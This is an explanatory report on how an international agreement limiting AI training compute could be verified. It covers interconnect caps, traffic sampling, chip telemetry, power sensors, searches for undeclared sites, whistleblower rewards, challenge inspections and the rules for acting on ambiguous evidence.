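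Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, partly because no pod would have enough memory to hold the model during training. This estimate is uncertain because an AI model generated the analysis behind it, and Lucid Computing had not yet built the system or had anyone try to break it. The estimate also depends on the traffic cap, and a cap ten times higher would lower it from 350 to 35.

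The design would be much less effective against hidden runs that train smaller models. It caps bandwidth at 1 gigabit per second for each pod of 72 chips, nine times what a participant in Covenant-72B needed. A pod's 13.5 TB of memory could hold a model with roughly 840 to 960 billion parameters during training, at 14 to 16 bytes per parameter, which is enough for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Lucid Computing accepts that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than today's largest.

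A limit on traffic between pods also can't stop training inside a single pod. By Lucid Computing's figures, one pod could perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second in training. At that rate, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days, 10²⁵ in 13 months and 10²⁶ in 11 years. Interconnect limits would therefore work well for a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but poorly for MIRI's lower limit.

Companies would also have to reorganise their services. Many AI products search the web or run code while they answer, and under this design they would have to do all of that outside the pod. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers.

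### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

A network tap collects the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Inspectors can use it to check whether the chips did the work that their owner declared:

1. The tap records each request that enters the data centre and each answer that leaves.
2. The owner declares which model produced the answers.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of requests.
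4. A separate cluster, which both sides trust, runs the same requests through the declared model.
5. Inspectors compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

As with missing chips, a sample of a few hundred would probably reveal large-scale cheating.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that sits where the data centre connects to the outside world and records only hashes, not readable text. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The owner keeps the original requests and answers for as long as the agreement requires, and inspectors see only the ones they ask for.

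Re-running the work also shows how much computing it needed. Inspectors can subtract this from what the chips could have done in the same time, a calculation that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. If 5 per cent of the capacity at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents were unexplained, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year at 40 per cent utilisation. That would be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is about six times the limit in MIRI's ban.

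The trusted cluster is probably the hardest part to arrange. It needs a copy of the model's parameters, which may be the company's most valuable secret, and the requests may contain customers' private information. Both governments would have to believe that the cluster leaks neither. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless differences from differences that indicate a false declaration.

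Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters and the analysis of intercepted data among the problems researchers still have to solve. A tap at the edge of a data centre also misses traffic between the chips inside. More taps inside the building would help, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built prototype taps.

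### Classifying work from the chips' own readings

Chips already measure their own power use, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to build a program that recognises training. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. Training stands out partly because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference.

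The program classified 98.2 per cent of half-minute recordings correctly. It also worked well on chip models that were missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. When the program had not seen the hardest kinds of disguise before, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of the training that used them. But it detected at least 99.6 per cent when the disguised training used several chips at once, which is the more important case because a large run needs many chips.

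False alarms are a bigger problem than the reported accuracy suggests. Even when nothing was disguised, the program mistook about 3 per cent of recordings of other work for training. At a site where 10,000 chips are all doing other work, this could mean 300 false alarms every half minute. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that repeatedly trigger them together.

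Companies have less reason to object to this method than to network taps, because the readings don't contain the model's parameters or anyone's text. But an owner who controls the machine can falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware will protect the readings, their transmission and the classifier, and leave building that hardware to others.

### Building the checks into the chip

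Baker and colleagues suggest making chips log traces of their work, which inspectors could analyse without seeing secret information. They think this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. Some of the technology it needs is already common, including secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it.

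It also requires the most trust in the chip. A government would have to believe that a rival country's manufacturer had not hidden a weakness in the design. Existing chips may be too insecure, and replacing millions of them would be very expensive.

Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the existing chips and attaching a second, secure processor to each one. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

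### Measuring power from outside

Inspectors can measure a chip's electricity supply with their own equipment, without relying on the chip itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their program identified training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings, including recordings of AI models that were new to the program.

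The tests also covered four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. For three of these disguises, the improved program detected at least 99 per cent of the training, even when it had not seen that disguise before. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an additional rule.

A fast probe could reveal more than an inspector needs to know. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements like these to reconstruct a model's structure and parameters. But their program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second. A treaty could specify a slow probe, which would probably expose less.

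#### Comparing the signal with the declared work

Both programs described so far learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that an owner might declare and flagged anything that looked different. On the test day, one H200 chip ran inference with 188 scored episodes of training hidden in it, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The method detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

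It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

An alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. Kimpson's method also raised alarms for ordinary non-AI computing that was missing from the declaration. The method suits an agreement that requires owners to declare everything their chips do, but it would be a nuisance for a cloud company whose customers can run any program they choose.

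The initial recording has to be complete and free of hidden training. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. But including training in the recording made the monitor miss later training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training runs. The experiment also used only one small model on one chip, while a commercial site may run many models under constantly changing demand.

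#### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power supply of an entire facility. When many chips train together, they compute at high power and then exchange data at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. A meter that takes two readings a second can detect this cycle.

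In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large run. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of recordings, but over a whole day the method still detected 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise. In a small training experiment, the disguise also required 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. All the power data was simulated, so the method still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

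The simulations cover training in which all the chips work in lockstep. In a low-communication run, the sites rarely synchronise with one another, but the chips within each site usually still synchronise after every batch. The rhythm should therefore still appear at each site, although Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Some legitimate work, such as processing requests in large batches, can produce a similar rhythm.

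#### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing a site has done. The energy that an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers and on the numbers themselves. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range on A100 chips. If the chip has time for it, the largest number of hidden operations that the meter can't rule out is

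((r₁ − r₀) × D + B) / h

where D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the most and the least energy that each of them might take, B is the uncertainty in the chip's background energy use, and h is the least energy that a hidden operation might take.

Suppose the owner of an A100 declares 1.3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, or 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The power these operations use is uncertain by about 143 watts, and background use adds another 41. That much power could run 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hidden 8-bit operations per second, 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

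This is a theoretical worst case. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Re-running the declared work would lower the theoretical maximum from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if inspectors could also see the chip's clock speed, and no method for this is ready. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the background power, the maximum falls to 0.059. If that share applied to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the owner could still hide about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations a year.

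### Why reinforcement learning is harder to rule out

Interconnect limits, telemetry and power sensors all depend on training being different from inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing is inference, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. For INTELLECT-2, generating these attempts took about four-fifths of the computing.

A registered site could do much of the work for a prohibited run by generating answers for it to train on, without training anything itself. Its chips would exchange little data with other groups of chips and use power much as they do when they serve customers. Re-running a sample would confirm that the declared model produced the answers, but not what the recipient did with them. The site's owner might not know how the answers are used, because a cloud company can sell inference to a customer who secretly uses it for training.

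Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that interconnect limits may not work against reinforcement learning, which they did not test. The same may be true of methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The possible exception for reinforcement learning matters to drafters because reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in AI.

Using declared sites for part of a hidden run also reduces the number of chips that someone has to hide. If declared sites did four-fifths of the work, disguised as ordinary inference, the hidden part of a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 780 H100-equivalents instead of 3,900.

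Inspectors may have a better chance of noticing updates to the model. The parameters change during the run, so the chips that generate attempts need new copies, whereas a site that serves a finished model rarely needs them. Loading a full copy of a 671 GB model would take nearly eight days at 1 MB per second, but only about an hour and a half under Lucid Computing's cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that models pass through a server that inspectors trust before reaching the chips. An agreement could require this for every change to the parameters, however small.

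Someone could still train a different model on answers from an approved, unchanged one. To investigate this, inspectors would need to know which customers receive unusually large numbers of answers. Companies would have to open their customer records, which they could keep private if inspectors relied only on interconnect limits and telemetry.

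## Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can't use power sensors or network taps until they know which buildings to put them in. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the third job to fail first as the limit on training falls, because smaller runs fit into smaller sites, which resemble a much larger number of ordinary buildings. If the parties track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

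Rahman rates six measures against hidden distributed training:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
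| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's own judgements, and nobody knows how often any of these measures would catch a hidden run, because there is no known case to test them on. Rahman rates the registry highly because a split run needs more chips than a centralised one, and gives the memory threshold a middling rating because it makes hidden runs more expensive without preventing them. Rahman gives no measure a high rating against states.

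### Satellite and thermal images

Analysts look for cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten compared what sites of three sizes need with what American commercial buildings normally have:

| Site in H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | 335–1,325 |
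| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of all buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

By these figures, chillers are no more common than cooling towers on smaller buildings. The larger site stands out because it has a lot of cooling equipment for a building of about 2,000 square metres. Large arrays of cooling towers are usually found on buildings at least nine times as big. An analyst therefore has to spot the equipment and judge its scale.

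The practical limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But the largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection.

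Thermal images add some information, because chips that run constantly keep a building's temperature within a narrow range day and night. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company SatVu offers thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels, and a 12-metre container covers two or three. A site with 16 H100s gives off about 16 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a household boiler. Scher and Thiergart write that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of the building, and the country can refuse to let them fly over it.

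Images alone could not enforce even a fairly high limit. A single site with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. Splitting a run across sites matters more when the developer is in a hurry. Finishing the same run in 100 days at 30 per cent of full speed would take about 39,000 H100-equivalents. One site of that size would draw 39 megawatts and be easy to find, but ten sites drawing 3.9 megawatts each might not be.

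Satellites are more useful for checking what a country says about its large sites. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements and found that they did not always match.

### Electricity records

Electricity companies can see which customers use a lot of power around the clock. These would include a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but also smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts each. Investigators would have to rule these customers out one by one, and would have many more to check if they were looking for smaller sites.

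The more serious problem is that the records belong to companies in the suspected country. Outsiders can sometimes use national statistics instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how economists compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high. A similar comparison might show that a country uses far more power than its declared data centres and other industries can explain, but it would not reveal a discrepancy of a few megawatts.

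Electricity records work best alongside images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. The records will not reveal any site that generates its own power.

### Internet traffic

The sites in a distributed run have to exchange data, but Rahman thinks that looking for this traffic on the internet would hardly work against anyone. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so investigators could see only how much data is sent and between which addresses. In Rahman's simulations, each site in a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American household can upload at 57.

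The traffic would be a little less ordinary than the comparison with households suggests. A site that uploaded 40 megabits per second all day would send 432 GB, and few homes send that much. But many businesses do when they back up files or stream video, and an operator who wanted to avoid attention would have some freedom to change the traffic pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the most distinctive traffic in an AI cluster stays inside the building.

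Governments could instead cap internet speeds, and the simulations suggest that a low enough cap would work. Reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the number of sites needed for 10²⁵ FLOP from 34 to about 3,100, and the hardware cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

Rahman rates caps highly against private groups but also calls them likely to be ineffective. These judgments are compatible because the ratings assume that a government has already put the caps in place. To do so, it would have to slow home connections to a fraction of their present speed and make sure that nobody bought a faster one, which Rahman considers politically unrealistic. Caps rate low against states because a government could exempt its own project.

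### Purchases and premises

Splitting a training run across several sites creates work that using a single site would avoid. Someone has to rent each building, arrange its electricity and internet connection, have the chips delivered, and send a technician when a chip breaks. Each of these steps leaves a record with another company.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that governments could compare these reports with customs data. A sudden rise in chip imports to a region with few declared data centres would be worth investigating. Banks already report suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one such report uncovered an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million.

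Larger training runs require more conspicuous hardware purchases. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a hidden run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost $441 million, which a private buyer would struggle to explain. But the 34-site network for 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 544 chips, or about one in 19,000 of the H100-equivalents added to the world's stock in 2025. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the hardware costs $1.6 million, which would look like a normal purchase for a small company.

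Ownership records also have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot link about 4.5 million AI chips to a particular company. About 1.1 million of these are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to reduce the total to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is not very reassuring, since a million H100s at 40 per cent of full speed could perform more than 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

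Financial records are probably most useful once investigators have a suspect. A bank can still produce a record of a payment five years later, even if the chips have since been moved.

### The chance that somebody reports a violation

Training a leading model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance crews and suppliers. Rahman argues that a distributed run would involve more people than a centralised one.

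If each of n insiders independently has a chance p of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, 200 insiders give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one report, and 1,000 give about 63 per cent. If each insider's chance rises to 1 per cent, 200 insiders give an 87 per cent chance. Persuading insiders to come forward can therefore matter more than how many there are.

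MIRI argued in an April 2026 blog post that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians who visited them would stay silent. In Rahman's simulations, even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 4,700 sites, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 34. A handful of trusted technicians could look after 34 sites. MIRI's argument is therefore convincing for the largest runs, but not for runs near the European limit or MIRI's own lower limit.

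The formula also assumes that all the insiders know something is wrong. An electrician who wires a room for two servers may never learn what they are for. If only 20 of 1,000 workers understand the project, the chance of a report falls from 63 per cent to 2 per cent. Nor would the room be an obvious violation under MIRI's draft, because an owner can keep 16 H100s in an office without registering them. Someone who had worked at several of the sites, or who handled the accounts, would have more reason to be suspicious.

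Insiders' decisions are also not independent when a state punishes informants, because they all have the same reason to stay silent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the state has frightened everyone into silence and a 10 per cent chance that it has failed. If it has failed, each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 1,000 insiders is only 10 per cent, and adding more insiders cannot raise it above that.

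This is a good reason to expect whistleblower programmes to work much better against companies than against governments, as Rahman's ratings suggest. Rahman's own explanation is that one country's programme can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project.

Baker and colleagues propose some ways to make reporting easier. Inspectors could show workers the parts of an official declaration that concern their own jobs. A worker who knows nothing about a forbidden training run might still notice that the declaration leaves out a room full of chips. Governments could also agree to send relevant staff for regular private meetings in a building that the inspectors control. If every meeting lasted the same length of time, nobody outside could tell who had reported something. Informants who couldn't safely go home could be offered asylum.

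The suspected government chooses whom to send, and it has no reason to send anyone from a project it hasn't declared. Inspectors could search publications and social media for people the government left out. Baker and colleagues accept that a state might still hide a project by using a few loyal people and telling each of them very little. Using AI for more of the engineering makes this easier because the project needs fewer engineers who might talk.

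### Paying informants

The best-known model for rewarding informants comes from American securities law. Under a programme Congress created in 2010, people whose information leads to a penalty can receive 10 to 30 per cent of it. Wasil and colleagues describe how three informants exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million in 2016, and the informants received $83 million, or 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that awards totalled about $600 million in 2023, which implies penalties of at least $2 billion.

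The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would extend this model to the smuggling of AI chips. Informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The agency that enforces export controls would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. It was pending in the House of Representatives on 11 June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026).

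The bill covers illegal exports, so someone who reported a forbidden training run on legally bought chips would get no reward. Rahman recommends a parallel programme for training runs, but fines may be too small to fund its rewards. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million, so an informant's share could be at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who may never work in the industry again. A government that broke a treaty might pay no fine at all, so the parties would probably need to set up a reward fund in advance.

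Large rewards may also tempt people to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues would pay only after someone had independently confirmed the allegation, which seems sensible even if it delays payment.

### Interviews and intelligence work

Interviews may reveal information that people would not volunteer. Scher and colleagues want officials to interview AI researchers, data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware sellers. Each government would conduct most of the interviews in its own country, and international inspectors would conduct a smaller number to check the government's reports.

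A group may find it hard to keep a false story consistent, but nobody knows how well interviews would work against a well-prepared group. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without the suspect's cooperation. They can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers, and they have decades of practice. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely to some extent on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would badly want to know if the other was cheating.

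The evidence may be hard to share, however. A government that reveals what it knows may also reveal how it found out, and other countries may not believe a rival's accusation without seeing the proof. Agencies can sometimes strengthen a case by placing sensors near a suspected building to pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone first has to know where to put them.

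### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection has the same limitation. It can establish whether a building contains undeclared chips, but inspectors need other information to know which building to inspect. MIRI suggests that the United States and China could also inspect random places. If 34 hidden sites were scattered among a million similar buildings, 18 random inspections would have about a 0.06 per cent chance of finding one.

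Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared chips as a supplement to other methods, and think distributed training will make inspections less effective. Rahman is more optimistic, because one successful inspection might lead inspectors to the rest of the network.

The record of earlier treaties is mixed. Rahman cites as the precedent New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. It had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team arrived, but it did not name the base until the team was in the country. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they chose or check that the other side had converted or destroyed a weapon.

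The two countries used this right heavily, carrying out 328 inspections in about nine years. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though Rahman dates them to between 2011 and 2022. The treaty expired in February 2026.

New START inspectors could choose only from sites the other country had declared. Their visits are a good model for surprise checks at registered data centres, but not a precedent for searching a building that the host country says has nothing to do with AI.

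The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate over what they see, to protect unrelated secrets, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival.

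No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2020, even though a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma had killed about 43 people two years earlier. Greengarden (2020) described such a request as uncharted territory in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW still keeps itself ready to carry one out (*Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). Governments may hesitate because a request is a public accusation, and they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

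Routine visits carry less of a stigma because inspectors don't have to accuse anyone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that, under some agreements, countries also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings next to a nuclear facility, and inspectors visit them. An AI agreement could similarly allow regular visits to commercial data centres whose operators say they have no AI chips.

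The convention's timetable would also be too slow for small AI sites. Its 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of waiting give a government five days, which is too short to move a chemical plant but long enough to drive two servers away in a van. An AI agreement would need access within hours, so inspectors would probably have to be based in the country permanently. Local police could seal the building while inspectors travelled, but the seal would be hard to trust if the government itself were the suspect.

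### What one site could reveal

Once inside a site, inspectors could count the chips and test what the model can do, since every site in an ordinary DiLoCo run holds a full copy of it. They could also estimate the size of the run from the model's parameter count and the training records.

Suppose they found a model with 160 billion parameters at a site with 16 H100-equivalents that had been running for six months, and the records showed that the model had processed 5 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, training it took

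6 × 160 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The site could have contributed only about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, even with 8-bit operations at 50 per cent utilisation, so about 95 per cent of the work must have happened elsewhere. The owner might claim to have started from someone else's published model, but inspectors could compare the two models. Inspectors would learn less if the run used pipeline parallelism, because each site would hold only some of the model's layers.

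Investigators could use the chips' serial numbers to find the seller, and then use the seller's invoices to find other chips that the same customer bought. Leases, electricity bills and maintenance contracts might show the same names at other addresses. The software might list the machines that the site exchanged updates with. An owner with enough warning could delete the digital records, but not the copies of invoices and contracts that other companies keep.

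Inspectors would then have to act before the operators of the other sites heard about the visit. A training run using Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of its sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once. A quota like New START's 18 inspections a year would cover only about half of a 34-site network. The drafters could avoid this by counting simultaneous visits to sites in the same suspected network as one inspection.

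## Acting on unclear evidence and revising the limits

Suppose inspectors enter an ordinary office and find 14 H100s training a language model. The owner says it is a small company's research project. Under MIRI's draft, owners may keep that many chips without registering them, and a site this small would need more than two years to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on new runs by itself. The inspectors may suspect that the site is part of a larger run, but they can't show this without the training records or a second site.

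Inspectors could more easily prove the smaller offence of training without approval. The draft agreement requires advance approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, and 14 H100s would reach that within about three weeks. An owner who admits to months of training has therefore admitted to an unapproved run. If this offence carried a substantial penalty, inspectors would not always have to prove the larger one. But the penalty would also apply to careless researchers, so it could not be very severe.

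### From a question to a penalty

Most odd readings have innocent explanations, so Baker and colleagues would begin by asking for clarification. They cite earlier work on arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts for this purpose. Experts who meet regularly can presumably settle many problems before anyone makes a public accusation.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can focus on the site, company or people concerned. They might sample more chips, interview more staff or re-run more of the declared work than would be practical everywhere. Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA often respond to ambiguous results by repeating a plant's whole inventory, which is slow, and the expense gives owners a reason to keep good records.

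The next step is to look at information that the owner would normally keep secret. A routine check might report only whether a site is complying. During an investigation, the parties could let the check report more, or let people read declarations that only software had read. Baker and colleagues would start with the owner's employees and let foreign inspectors read the code only if necessary. A few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm, though far too little to leak a large model's parameters.

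In an emergency, the inspecting side could demand that some or all of the declared clusters shut down during the investigation. At $2 an hour per H100, a week's shutdown would cost about $3.4 million for 10,000 chips and $340 million for a million. Shutting down a large site could be worthwhile, because 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The shutdown would not stop undeclared chips. A government might also make accusations just to switch off a rival's data centres, so the agreement should provide compensation for owners when a suspicion proves wrong.

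Sometimes the evidence will remain unclear. Suppose a party is responsible for ten unrelated incidents, each with a 30 per cent chance of being a violation. The chance that at least one was a violation is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. But if the other parties punish only incidents they are at least 90 per cent sure were violations, they will punish none of the ten. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, so that no party can build up a large violation from small ambiguous ones.

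The drawback is that an honest country with many data centres will also produce many odd readings. Extra monitoring would be a good partial penalty, because it places a fairly small burden on an innocent party and may show whether a violation occurred.

### How many alerts would be genuine

The cheap early steps matter because hidden sites are rare. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 lawful small clusters and one hidden network of 34 nodes, the number that Rahman's simulations give for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A program that screens electricity and purchase records flags 90 per cent of the hidden nodes and 1 per cent of the lawful clusters:

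- Genuine alerts: 0.9 × 34 ≈ 31
- False alarms: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

Only 3 per cent of the alerts are genuine, even though the program correctly classifies 99 per cent of lawful clusters. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors picked 20 of these alerts at random, they would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden node.

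Now suppose investigators first check every alert another way, perhaps by asking for the owner's business records, and this check is just as accurate. It would keep about 28 of the genuine alerts and 10 of the false ones, so 74 per cent of the remaining alerts would be genuine. Twenty inspections would then find about 15 nodes.

This works only if the two checks are wrong about different sites. A hospital with unusually heavy computing might look suspicious in both its electricity records and its purchases. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, 500 would remain and about 5 per cent of the remaining alerts would be genuine.

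The example also assumes that a hidden network exists. If the chance of that were only one in ten, an alert that passed both accurate checks would have about a 22 per cent chance of being genuine. Investigators could use the number of such alerts to help judge whether a network exists, since they would expect 38 with one and 10 without. The number of alerts from the first screening would not help, because the difference between 1,031 with a network and 1,000 without could easily be chance.

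### Who decides, and on what evidence

MIRI's draft gives some of these decisions to individual governments and others to its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

| Step in the draft | Who decides | Evidence required | Can the US or China veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|
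| Request for an explanation | Any party | A concern | No |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | "Credible information" | Yes |
| Switching off declared chips | Technical body | Checks cannot give enough assurance | Yes |
| Finding a violation and choosing a penalty | Executive Council | Not stated | Yes |
| Sabotage, seizure or military action | Any party | "Credible evidence" | No |

A party asked for an explanation must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope that governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone if the deadlines are short. But asking about a hidden site gives its owner five days to empty it. The draft also lets a party request an inspection without first asking for an explanation, which would make more sense for undeclared sites.

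The veto is a bigger problem because the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a suspected country needs the support of three-quarters of the council to stop an inspection.

Either country can veto the milder responses but not the most drastic one, because the draft lets any party take "protective actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The council reviews an action only after it has begun, and a member that took the action could block criticism of itself.

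Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues also argue that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme and receive everything the technical body learns, so each could reach a conclusion without a formal finding. This makes the veto less damaging, but other countries would still have to decide which of the two to believe.

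It would be better if a suspected member lost its vote on inspections of its own territory, though both countries might refuse to sign on those terms. As a compromise, each country could have a few inspections a year that the other could not block.

The draft doesn't define "credible", and it sets no standard for finding a violation. In the example above, some governments might call an alert credible at 22 per cent, while others would want much more than 74. The standard should rise with the harm a mistake would cause, so a modest probability could justify an inspection, but military action should require near certainty. Governments are unlikely to agree on percentages, but they could agree on kinds of evidence, such as two independent sources for an inspection and physical evidence from a site before any penalty.

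The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent, which is very hard to do. But this also means that a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP could formally justify protective action, limited only by the requirement that the action be necessary and proportionate.

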